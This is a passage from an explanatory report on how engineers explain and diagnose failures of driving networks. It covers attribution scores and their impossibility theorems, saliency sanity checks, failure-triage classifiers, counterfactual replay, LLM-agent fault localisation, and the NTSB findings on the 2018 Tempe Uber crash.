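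If glare blinds the camera, the AND machine fails to brake and hits the obstacle, while the OR machine still brakes. The Shapley values would not have shown whether either machine could cope with losing a sensor.

The two machines get the same scores because of completeness. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores must add up to 1, and the two sensors play the same part, so any method that gives equal scores to inputs with the same role must give each sensor 1/2. Integrated Gradients does the same. It needs slopes, so the machines must also have outputs between 0 and 1, for example *x*₁*x*₂ for the AND machine and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ for the OR machine. At a fraction *α* of the way from the baseline, the slope for either sensor is *α* in the AND machine and 1 − *α* in the OR machine, and both average 1/2. The plain gradient does distinguish the machines, because it uses only the slope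 at the end of the path, which is 1 in the AND machine and 0 in the OR machine. Removing one sensor and checking the output also distinguishes them.

| Score for each sensor | AND machine | OR machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Random masking | 1/2 | 1 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Change in output when the sensor is removed | 1 | 0 |

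Random masking produces different scores for the two machines, but a heat map that colours each score relative to the highest would look the same for both.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes a weakness of removing one feature at a time. When two inputs do the same job, as in the OR machine, both score zero, and a careless reader might conclude that neither matters. Removing both sensors at once corrects that impression. Four runs, one for each combination of working sensors, are enough to describe either machine completely, but a machine with twenty sensors would need over a million.

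### What complete scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. They ask what a person can infer, from the scores alone, about how the network's output would change if feature *j* moved by up to *δ* from its actual value and everything else stayed the same. For example, an engineer might want to know whether the car would have braked less hard for a cyclist half a metre further away.

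The theorem covers every method that is both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem holds under two conditions. First, feature *j* must be able to vary continuously over a range around its actual value, and the baseline must include values of *j* outside that range. Second, the family of possible models must include functions that take any given shape near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

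Take any two behaviours that someone wants to distinguish, such as an output that rises with feature *j* and one that falls. Any rule that chooses between them by looking at the scores then obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of recognising a falling output, and specificity is its chance of recognising a rising one, both for the network on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better.

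Suppose a network's only input is the gap to a cyclist, with an actual value of 12 metres and a baseline of 50. Completeness requires the gap's score to equal the braking strength at 12 metres minus the strength at 50, say 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. One network might brake harder as the gap shrinks below 12 metres, while another brakes less, perhaps because it treats very close objects as dirt on the lens. If both brake equally at 12 metres and at 50, the gap scores 0.6 in both, so the score cannot distinguish the sensible network from the dangerous one. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs, because the proof can use networks in which only one input has any effect.

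The theorem rules out reliably inferring a network's behaviour from scores that satisfy both completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that misleading networks exist, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and found the right answers by varying the features directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tables, the plain gradient and two other methods that use only the network's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests covered single pixels, though,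 while an engineer is more likely to ask about a whole object, such as a cyclist. The theorem extends to groups of features, but it is less clear how often the scores for trained networks are misleading at that scale.

For sufficiently small changes the gradient is fully reliable, as Bilodeau and colleagues also proved. For anything larger, their remedy is to state the question precisely and put it to the network. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least *ε* when one feature moves by up to *δ*. Try *n* random values in that range and look at the outputs. If the output can never change faster than *L* times the change in the feature, this procedure raises no false alarms and finds a real effect with a probability of

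1 − (1 − 2*ε* / *Lδ*)ⁿ

With *ε* at 1%, *δ* at 5% and *L* at 1, five tries find the effect 92% of the time. If ten features can move together, similar reliability takes about 20,000 tries, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. A computer can easily run a network 20,000 times, but finding a trustworthy value of *L* for a large driving network is harder, and without one the formula gives no guarantee. Even so, a single try that changes the output proves that the output depends on the features that were changed, which no attribution score can prove.

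### Rankings that change with retraining

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a single trained network, but companies retrain their networks. Caraker and colleagues examined how retraining affects rankings of features by overall importance, meaning the average size of a feature's score over many examples. These rankings can change when features are correlated. A car's gap to a cyclist and its time to collision, for example, carry much of the same information, so training can produce a network that relies on either.

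Ideally, a ranking of features would have three properties. It is *faithful* if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature the higher score. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced. It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features without ties. This sense of completeness is unrelated to whether the scores add up to a particular total.

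Now suppose training can produce two equally good models: model A, in which the gap scores higher, and model B, in which the time to collision does. A complete ranking must put one of these features first. If it puts the gap first, stability requires the gap to come first for model B too, but faithfulness requires the time to collision to come first there, which is a contradiction. Putting the time to collision first leads to the same contradiction with model A. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. Caraker and colleagues confirmed the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

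The argument holds only if models A and B both exist. To find out how often they do, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one pair of correlated features was unstable, meaning that more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. Among datasets with 20 or more features, the share was 93%. Correlation alone doesn't cause this instability. A consumer loan dataset had three correlated pairs but no unstable ones, because one feature in each pair was clearly more useful than the other.

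These models were boosted decision trees trained on tables, which are very different from a network that processes camera images. There is less evidence on neural networks. When Caraker and colleagues trained 20 of them on measurements of breast tumours, the order of 87% of feature pairs changed between networks. Repeating the SHAP estimate on a single network changed the order of only 11% of pairs, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

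The proposed remedy is to train many models, usually at least 25, and average their feature scores. On artificial data, this cut the rate of disagreement over correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Some pairs of features need more models, such as the two most interchangeable tumour measurements, for which the rate was still about 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50.

The price is more than the computing time. Features that are truly interchangeable end up tied, so the ranking is no longer complete, and the average loses whatever was peculiar to each model. For an engineer investigating a hard stop, that is a serious loss. The network in the car is one particular network, and if it happened to rely on the gap, an average over 25 others would hide the fact. Averaging suits general statements about what a training procedure tends to produce. An investigator can do without stability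 and rank the features for the one network that was driving, as long as nobody expects the ranking to survive the next software update. (Correlated inputs cause similar trouble for models that sort failures by cause.)

### Checking a heat map against the network

Doubts about heat maps predate these proofs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so its heat maps should differ from those of the trained network. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, produced the same maps as before. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible long after the network could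 no longer recognise one, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their examples. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had mattered. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network, made pictures that looked very much like some of the heat maps. Many people had accepted heat maps because they outlined the right object, but an outline is easy to get from the image alone.

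*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the tests' results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when images contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to detectors. Petsiuk and colleagues had already reported that D-RISE maps become unintelligible when the weights are random. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, so the map could still mark the wrong parts of the image.

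A more demanding test, *deletion*, blanks out the pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how quickly the detection weakens. If the map is faithful, the detection score should fall early, leaving a small area under the curve of score against pixels removed. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to this kind of test in 2017 because a half-blanked image looks like nothing in the training data, so the output may drop because the image is strange rather than because it has lost the pixels the network relied on.

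Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, found another problem with the deletion test. The audit used a standard detector, YOLOv8s, without retraining, and two datasets filmed from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. From each dataset it took 300 detected pedestrians, 100 each from the least confident, middle and most confident thirds of detections. Florez-Zela set these thirds before computing any explanation. For each pedestrian, D-RISE made five heat maps from 2,000 masks each, on a crop about three times as wide and high as the person. The deletion test then measured how faithful the maps were.

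The area under the curve depends on the strength of the detection before any deletion as well as on the faithfulness of the map. A larger area means a less faithful map, but a detection that begins at a strength of 0.2 has a small area however poor its map is. The rank correlation between the area and the initial strength was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall, so much of what the measure captured was the strength of the detection. This helps explain why the maps for the weakest detections appeared the most faithful. The average area rose from 0.083 in the least confident third to 0.200 in the most confident in PIE, and from 0.039 to 0.161 in JAAD.

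Florez-Zela therefore compared only detections of similar starting strength. In the three middle bands, from 0.2 to 0.8, the area was still larger in PIE than in JAAD, by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048, which are large differences for a measure that averaged 0.112. In the weakest and strongest bands there was no clear difference. So the same detector and explanation method produce less faithful explanations on one set of streets than on another, and detection strength does not account for it. The cause might be differences in lighting, in the size of pedestrians, or in how much of each pedestrian is hidden.

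The audit also tested EigenCAM, a much faster method that summarises the activity of one layer without considering any particular detection. Its average area was 0.350, about three times that of D-RISE. The comparison probably favours D-RISE, which gets its scores by blanking out parts of the image, just as the deletion test does. The audit covered only one detector and two datasets, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other systems. Because it needed a detection to explain, it did not cover pedestrians the detector missed altogether. Florez-Zela recommends checking the quality of explanations separately in each operating domain before anyone uses heat maps for debugging, for monitoring or as evidence in a safety case. Heat maps that proved faithful on sunny streets in one city would need a new check for rain or for another city.

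### Finding causes to test

Heat maps can still help someone who will go on to run an experiment. A wrong lead then wastes some time, but a right one may be something nobody had thought of. Petsiuk and colleagues found an example when they averaged the D-RISE maps of every sink in a large collection of photographs. The average was bright above the sink. The detector had learned to find sinks using the tap, which the people who labelled the photographs had not counted as part of the sink.

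They also planted a shortcut by putting a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant in a detector's training images. When they moved the dot onto an empty background, the detector reported a hydrant there, and the heat map highlighted the dot. The average map for all hydrants had a bright spot in the same corner, which would have been a warning to an engineer who didn't know about the dots.

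D-RISE can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed, because a person can draw the missing box by hand. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. The detector was responding to the straps, so Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the backpack was lost in a later step, such as the one that discards overlapping boxes. If the map had highlighted nothing, the detector would probably never have learned what such a backpack looks like. An engineer could run the same test for the fallen e-scooter rider in one of the Zoox recalls to help decide whether to change the processing or the training data.

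Attribution maps can also warn of planning errors. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) tested this for three end-to-end planners on recorded drives and reported a useful signal. The maps can give this warning even if they don't faithfully show what the planner relied on, as long as they look different, for whatever reason, when the planner is about to go wrong.

Confirming that a network relied on the regions a heat map marks requires changing the input. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) tested this on PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. A heat map marked the regions that seemed to matter, which looked like sensible things for a driver to watch. The researchers then shifted only those regions sideways in the image. The steering angle changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, so those regions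 controlled most of the steering.

That experiment confirmed where the important information was, but a marked region may contain several things. If the heat map of a hard stop is bright over a cyclist in a green cycle lane, the network may be reacting to the cyclist, the paint or both together. An engineer can make three copies of the recording, one with the lane painted grey, one with the cyclist erased and one with both changes, and run the network on each. As with the two sensors, the engineer must compare the results to tell a network that needs both cues from one that brakes for either.

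## Can a learned failure-triage model tell engineers why a machine failed?

Engineers can edit a recording several ways to find out what triggered one hard stop, but a test fleet produces far more failures than they can study this way. Before anyone studies a failure, someone has to decide which team should look at it. This step, called *failure triage*, assigns the failure to the component or cause responsible so that the right people can fix it. Reviewers first did this by hand, and developers have since tried to train models to do it.

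### Triage by hand

*Machine Learning for Triaging Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhou, 2018) describes the manual process. Uber filed this patent application in March 2017, when it was developing its own driverless cars. The application defines a failure as any moment when the car behaved in an undesirable way. This includes collisions, near misses, uncomfortable manoeuvres, freezing because the car cannot find a path, and *disengagements*, in which a human takes over or the system hands back control.

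The log marks the time of each failure. A reviewer opens the log in a tool that replays the car's surroundings, as its sensors recorded them, in the seconds around the failure. The tool can also simulate what the car would have done if nobody had taken over. The reviewer then chooses a label such as "perception system", and a ticket goes to the team that maintains that system.

Zhou calls this label the reviewer's "estimate" of which system was responsible. Reviewers are expensive, it is hard to add more of them as the fleet grows, and two reviewers may label the same event differently.

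### Uber's automated version

Zhou's replacement is a classifier, a model that sorts events into categories. Software first extracts input features from the log around each failure. The many candidates include the car's speed and acceleration before and after the event, the brake torque, the distance to the stop line, whether the map was valid, the outside temperature, and whether the wipers and headlights were on. Some features already resemble reasons, such as the logged reason for a stop, or the part of the software that contributed the largest penalty to the planned movement.

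The classifier might be a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of tests to the features, with the label decided by a vote across the trees. Zhou also allows for a neural network and several other types. The classifier outputs either a single category or a probability for each category. The categories are perception, prediction, motion planning, localisation (working out the car's own position), hardware and firmware, and "other". Classification takes about a second per failure, and staff can still assess low-confidence cases by hand.

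It trains on old logs that reviewers have already labelled, and training reduces the difference between its output and their labels. What it estimates is therefore

P(a reviewer would write "perception" | features)

and the engineer wants to know the probability that perception caused the failure. The two match only as far as the reviewers were right. Zhou expects the classifier to be more consistent and more accurate than people. Consistency does follow from using one model for every event. Accuracy could improve too where reviewers make random slips, since a model fitted to thousands of labels tends to average these out. But if reviewers habitually blame the planner for stops that a phantom object caused, the classifier will copy the habit, and a test against more labels from the same reviewers will count its mistakes as correct answers.

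A triage model can learn shortcuts too. If most of the failures in the rain in its training data were perception failures, it could score well by labeling every failure "perception" whenever the wipers were on. It would then send a braking fault that occurred in the rain to the wrong team.

An engineer learns little from even a correct label. A ticket marked "perception, 80%" doesn't show whether the detector missed an object, reported one that wasn't there or misjudged its speed. Unless the ticket includes the features that produced the label, the engineer has to open the recording and diagnose the failure from scratch, and may find that the logged stop reason was more informative than the label computed from it. A ranking of the features helps less than it seems to, because correlated features such as speed and brake torque can swap ranks whenever the classifier is retrained.

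In Zhou's application, the company not only labels a failure but also sends a second car along the same path, or simulates the drive, and classifies the new data. A different result suggests that the fault is specific to the first car, which goes in for service. A matching result suggests a problem in the software that the whole fleet shares, or in the map, which may lack a newly installed stop sign. This works as an experiment because it changes the car and keeps the route the same, but it is a rough one because the traffic will also have changed and both results depend on the classifier's labels.

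### Disengagements in Tartu

The Autonomous Driving Lab at the University of Tartu in Estonia tests its software in a Lexus SUV with a safety driver. Staff used to watch the video of every disengagement and record the reasons in spreadsheets. In *Automating the Classification of Disengagements Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hein (2025) trained classifiers to automate this work, using 160 disengagements from 27 recordings made in October and November 2023.

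| Label | Reason for the takeover | Recorded events | Real events in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Something blocked the car | 65 | 1 |
| Safety | The driver judged the situation unsafe | 30 | 1 |
| Pedestrian crossing | A pedestrian wanted to cross | 24 | 1 |
| Turnback | The car had to turn round | 14 | 1 |
| Localisation | The car had trouble determining its position | 13 | 1 |
| Give way | The car was approaching a give-way junction | 12 | 1 |
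| Speed | The road's limit was above the 50 km/h allowed for the car | 1 | 0 |
| Stop | The car had to leave a bus stop | 1 | 0 |

Only one of these labels, "localisation", names a component. Most of the others describe a situation, and several cover takeovers that the lab had planned. An engineer who receives the label "obstacle" still doesn't know whether perception put the obstacle in the wrong place or the planner failed to find a way round it.

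Hein trained a separate neural network for each label. Each network takes in 484 quantities at 1,304 points in time over the five seconds before the takeover, and outputs the probability that its label applies. An event gets a network's label if only that network outputs more than 0.5. If several do, the event is labeled "uncertain", and if none does, it is labeled "undetermined".

For training, Hein added small random changes to the recorded events until every label had 320 examples. All 320 examples for "speed" came from a single event, and so did those for "stop". Hein built the test set from six real events, one for each of the other labels, by making five slightly altered versions of each. The networks classified all 30 versions correctly.

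That perfect score is weak evidence because five versions of one event are nearly the same event, which leaves only six independent successes. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would get six out of six about once in four attempts (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Hein recommends more data and further testing before anyone relies on the networks. *Automated Classification of ADS Disengagements Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a workshop paper by Hein, Gullu and colleagues on the same approach, reports high performance for six of the eight labels.

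Hein also used SHAP to find which quantities mattered most for each label. For "obstacle" they were mainly the positions and heights of detected objects, for "turnback" the steering, and for "localisation" the satellite positioning signals and the car's movement. These are sensible choices, which makes it less likely that the networks depended on something absurd. But they explain a network's label rather than the cause of the takeover. The networks receive the car's own list of detected objects but no camera images. If the detector missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the networks' input too, so the failures that engineers most need to find may be the hardest to recognise.

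### Why most flagged events can be wrong

A classifier with respectable scores can still produce mostly false alarms when the failures it looks for are rare. In a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 failures, 80 come from perception. The classifier catches 80% of these (64) and wrongly flags 10% of the rest (92).

| | Flagged as perception | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception failures | 64 | 16 | 80 |
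| Other failures | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the 156 flagged events, or 41%, are perception failures. The perception team has to work out that the other 92 tickets belong elsewhere, while 16 of its own failures go to other teams. With *p* as the share of perception failures, *s* as the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* as the share of other failures that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flag is right is

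*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on *p*, the share of failures caused by perception. If perception caused half of all failures, the same classifier would flag 400 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 89% of its flags would be right. A test set with equal numbers of each kind of failure therefore overstates how reliable the flags would be where perception failures are rarer. Tartu's test set had equal numbers by design, but on the road, obstacles accounted for 65 takeovers and bus stops for one.

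Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The classifier labels 892 of the 1,000 events correctly, but a program that never answered "perception" would label 920 correctly. To make 90% of the flags correct without missing more perception failures, the developers would have to reduce the share of other failures that are wrongly flagged from 10% to under 0.8%.

### Running the failure again

Better scores would mean more reliable labels, but they would not show whether the failure depended on the component named. Engineers can test this with *counterfactual replay*, in which they rerun a recorded or simulated event with one thing changed and see whether the failure still occurs. In a modular car, they can replace the perception module's list of objects with the objects' true positions, checked against the video. If the car no longer brakes, the perception error was necessary for the hard stop.

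A recording alone allows only a short replay. Once the car brakes less than it originally did, its position changes and the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would see. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) stress that root causes are hard to isolate because each module can run thousands of times during one scenario, and its outputs affect what the sensors pick up next. Beyond the first moments, a replay needs a simulator that can generate new sensor data and plausible reactions from other road users. It may also need repeating, because the same simulated scenario doesn't always end the same way.

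Replay can also show that a failure had more than one cause. Suppose perception placed a cyclist one metre too close and the planner kept an unusually large margin, and correcting either one would prevent the hard stop. A triage label can record only one of these causes, and engineers must still make the design decision about which to change, because replay cannot settle it.

### Sufficient and necessary causes

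In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) work out what replay can establish when several things contribute to a failure. In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles. They treat the network as a black box, remove obstacles and run the drive again.

A *sufficient* explanation is a smallest possible set of obstacles that produces the same crash when everything else is gone. A *necessary* explanation is a smallest possible set whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash. "Smallest possible" means that no obstacle in the set is superfluous. In one scene the car hits obstacle 6:

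| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacle 3 is part of a sufficient explanation for the crash, but removing it alone doesn't prevent the crash because obstacle 1 can take its place. An engineer who changed one thing at a time would wrongly conclude that neither obstacle matters, just as removing one sensor at a time from the OR machine makes neither sensor seem to matter. Removing both obstacles prevents the crash, although the two alone are not enough to cause it.

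Engineers who want to reproduce a rare crash, perhaps to collect more examples of it, should keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest. To learn what would have avoided the crash, they need the necessary set.

Trying every set soon takes a lot of computation. With 19 obstacles, there are 262,144 possible sets to remove, even if the one that the car hits always stays in place. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search by first trying 50 random removals. Each obstacle gets a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest set containing it whose removal prevented the crash. The software then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the crash disappears, and puts back any that it didn't need to remove.

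They tested this on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators. For groups of 20 crashes, the search took between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs, compared with 159 to 3,169 when they tried sets in order of size. It needed fewer runs in every group, though the difference was sometimes small in MetaDrive, the more realistic simulator. They also used the necessary sets to look for the smallest change to a scene that would let the car pass. With 400 runs, this nearly always found a smaller change than either a random search or an earlier method called DeCaF.

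The method works only when engineers can rerun the scenario, and the published tests used fixed obstacles and the same starting state every time. It also attributes the crash to parts of the scene, such as a cyclist, that engineers can't remove from a real street. They still have to find out what in the software made that combination of parts dangerous.

### Shares of blame across components

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, assign failures to components using only images, without a driving scenario. One of their test systems inspects railway lines. A detector finds objects in the camera image and passes some, such as speed signs, to one of five smaller networks that read the details.

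They alter each image with simulated fog, snow, blur or noise and run it through the system again. For every component, they define relations that should hold between its outputs before and after. The detector, for instance, should report no new objects, its boxes should still overlap the old ones by more than 90%, and the labels should stay the same. The system fails a trial if any component breaks its relations. Component *i* then gets the score

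FC*ᵢ* = trials in which component *i* breaks a relation / trials in which the system fails

and its share of the blame is

*αᵢ* = FC*ᵢ* / Σ FC*ⱼ*

If the detector deviates in 90 of 100 failed trials and the sign reader in 60, their scores are 0.9 and 0.6, and their shares are 60% and 40%. But the sign reader may not be faulty, because the detector may have passed it a badly cropped sign each time. Repairing the detector would then remove all of the failures. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the execution records capture observed dependencies, which may differ from the causal ones.

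In the railway system, the detector had the highest score under all ten reported image alterations. In fog, it scored 0.45, the speed sign reader 0.30 and the main signal reader 0.10. The formula requires the scores to add up to 1, but these don't, so they are safer to use as a ranking than as percentages. The tests used only two of the five smaller networks.

The method also counts any change in output as a fault, whether or not the original output was correct. A detector passes if it misses the same signal in both clear weather and fog. SETA can therefore help a team decide which component to make more robust, but it doesn't diagnose a particular incident.

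### From a recording to the faulty code

Engineers often have a recording of a real incident but no simulation of it. In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) present HINT, which diagnoses a failure from its recording, the design documents and the source code, without rerunning the scenario. They built it for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

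One of their examples shows how the most visible symptom can mislead. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had room to overtake, so the planner looked overcautious. But the prediction module had wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. A faulty condition in the module's more than 29,000 lines of code had discarded the correct forecasts for nearby vehicles and left only wrong ones.

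HINT works in two phases:

1. It puts the messages from all modules on a common timeline and finds the interval in which the car broke a formal rule, for example by colliding. It also draws the scene from above. A language model proposes modules that may be at fault and checks each one against the recording, to tell a module that started the trouble from one that only passed it on.
2. Within the chosen module, it works out which code was relevant to the failure. It compares what the design documents require of that code with what the code does, and ranks the pieces that differ most.

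Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 faults they had planted in Apollo and 9 real ones from its history. HINT found the right module for 8 of the 9 real faults. For 7 of them, its top five candidates included the faulty class, a block of related functions in the code. Claude Code, a general coding agent, included the faulty class in its top five for 5 of the 9. Nine real faults are too few for a firm estimate, but HINT also did better on the planted faults, where its top five included the right class in 67% of cases, compared with 29% for Claude Code.

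HINT assumes that each failure comes mainly from one module, which excludes cases like the cyclist whose distance and safety margin were both wrong. The faults in the study were all in written code, such as an inverted condition or a wrong threshold. None were in perception, and the failure always followed within five seconds. If a learned detector misses a cyclist, there may be no faulty line to find, because the code that runs the network can implement its design correctly even when the weights are unsuitable.

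### Language-model agents for mining trucks

Volvo runs driverless trucks in mines, where people often report failures in a few words after a truck has stopped. The time on the ticket can be off by minutes, and the reporter's theory about the cause may be wrong. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of language-model agents that start from such a ticket and one recording of several gigabytes.

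Conventional software first searches the recording for errors and unusual signals, and a language model condenses the results into a timeline. Up to five agents then investigate separately. One builds a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the symptom through the conditions that could have produced it. Another traces the code, and another looks for recent changes that might have introduced the fault. Only one agent receives the reporter's theory, so that it can't bias the others. Agents must give evidence against each hypothesis they propose or state that they found none. The software merges similar hypotheses and ranks them partly by how many agents proposed them.

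The researchers tested the group on 12 past incidents with known fixes and compared it with a single agent that used the same model and tools. The group named the faulty file in its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, and the single agent did so in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the group and $0.94 for the single agent. With only 12 incidents, chance could explain a difference of two.

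In one incident, a truck reached the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The software searched for impassable ground only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the software did not detect the edge. The reporter had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control, as did all three of the single agent's hypotheses. One agent in the group, which had never received the reporter's theory, found the fault, but its explanation was ranked third because no other agent had proposed it. Ignoring reporters altogether would also have been a mistake, because in another incident the only agent to produce the correct explanation was the one that had the reporter's theory.

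Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers, who could see the actual fix, judged whether any of the top three hypotheses identified the defect. In three cases the group had named a file or module that the fix changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of what had gone wrong. One engineer accepted a hypothesis in 9 cases and the other in 4. Since they disagreed this much even knowing the fix, a single reviewer's labels are an unreliable basis for training a triage model.

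The agents' hypotheses are also untested. Seegers and colleagues designed the method to work without replay, so it can be used where no simulation of the incident exists, and they propose simulating the hypotheses as future work. Agreement between the agents is weaker support than agreement between independent investigators, because the agents all use the same language model and timeline. The timeline may also omit a cause that left no unusual signal. Still, each engineer judged that the timeline narrowed the search to the right area or better in 9 of the 12 cases.

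### When there is only one component

Most of these methods need a machine whose parts engineers can inspect separately. Shaw and colleagues limited their survey of debugging to modular systems because many debugging techniques assume access to internal modules, and because debugging an end-to-end driving model is largely the same as analysing any other neural network.

If a single end-to-end network drives the vehicle, most of Uber's categories no longer apply, and the log has no object list, predicted paths or stop reason from which to extract features. Engineers cannot substitute the cyclist's true position, because the network has no place to enter it. SETA would have only one component to score, so it would always assign that component 100% of the blame. Zheng and colleagues describe end-to-end networks as a different setting from the one HINT addresses. An agent that searches the code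 would find the program that runs the network but not the behaviour stored in its weights.

End-to-end systems that keep intermediate outputs give engineers more information for diagnosing a failure. For example, SparseDrive's list of road users would let engineers check whether it had detected a cyclist.

For a network without such outputs, engineers can still change the scene. The method of Yaacov and colleagues works on any controller they can simulate, since it doesn't require access to the controller's internals. It might show that a car brakes hard only when a cyclist and a parked van are both present. The engineers would then have a scenario to reproduce and a reason to collect more recordings of cyclists beside vans. They still wouldn't know whether the network misclassified the van as a moving vehicle or predicted that the cyclist would swerve, and these errors might call for different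 training data. If they retrain the network on the new recordings, every weight may change, so they also have to check that it still handles the scenes it handled before.

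## What does an unreadable model do to accountability after a crash?

After a crash, engineers, the police, a regulator, an insurer and the victim or the victim's family all want answers. They need a record of what happened, an explanation of why the machine acted as it did, and a person or company that answers for the harm by paying, losing a licence or appearing in court. An unreadable model mainly makes the explanation harder to get. The record may also be missing because nobody stored the data, or unavailable because a company keeps it secret. Replacing the network with a white-box model would not help in either case.

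### Tempe, 2018: a full record and a partial explanation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a video on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, obtained the car's data from Uber, including a playback of what the sensors had picked up. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the system labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

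| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
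| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The harm came from what the software did with its wrong labels. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Without those positions, it couldn't tell how the object was moving, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for the system to use the object's movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Neither prediction allowed for someone walking across the road. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have been enough, because the software didn't assign the goal of crossing to people outside a crosswalk.

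A second set of rules governed braking. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they made the system delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s². If braking within that limit still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes a little over 8 m/s², above the limit. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, if the brakes had taken hold at once. The car was doing 39 mph just before it hit her.

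People had written all these rules and could read them, so the log and the rules were enough to explain most of the failure without interpreting a trained network. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The log and the rules don't show why the perception system classified the woman as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The NTSB treated such errors as a limitation that Uber should have expected and guarded against. The case is also a caution for advocates of white-box models, because readable rules protect people only if someone checks them.

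Assigning responsibility was harder than reconstructing the events. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The agency does not assign legal fault, and US law bars its accident reports from civil suits for damages. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

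### Cruise, 2023: what the company left out

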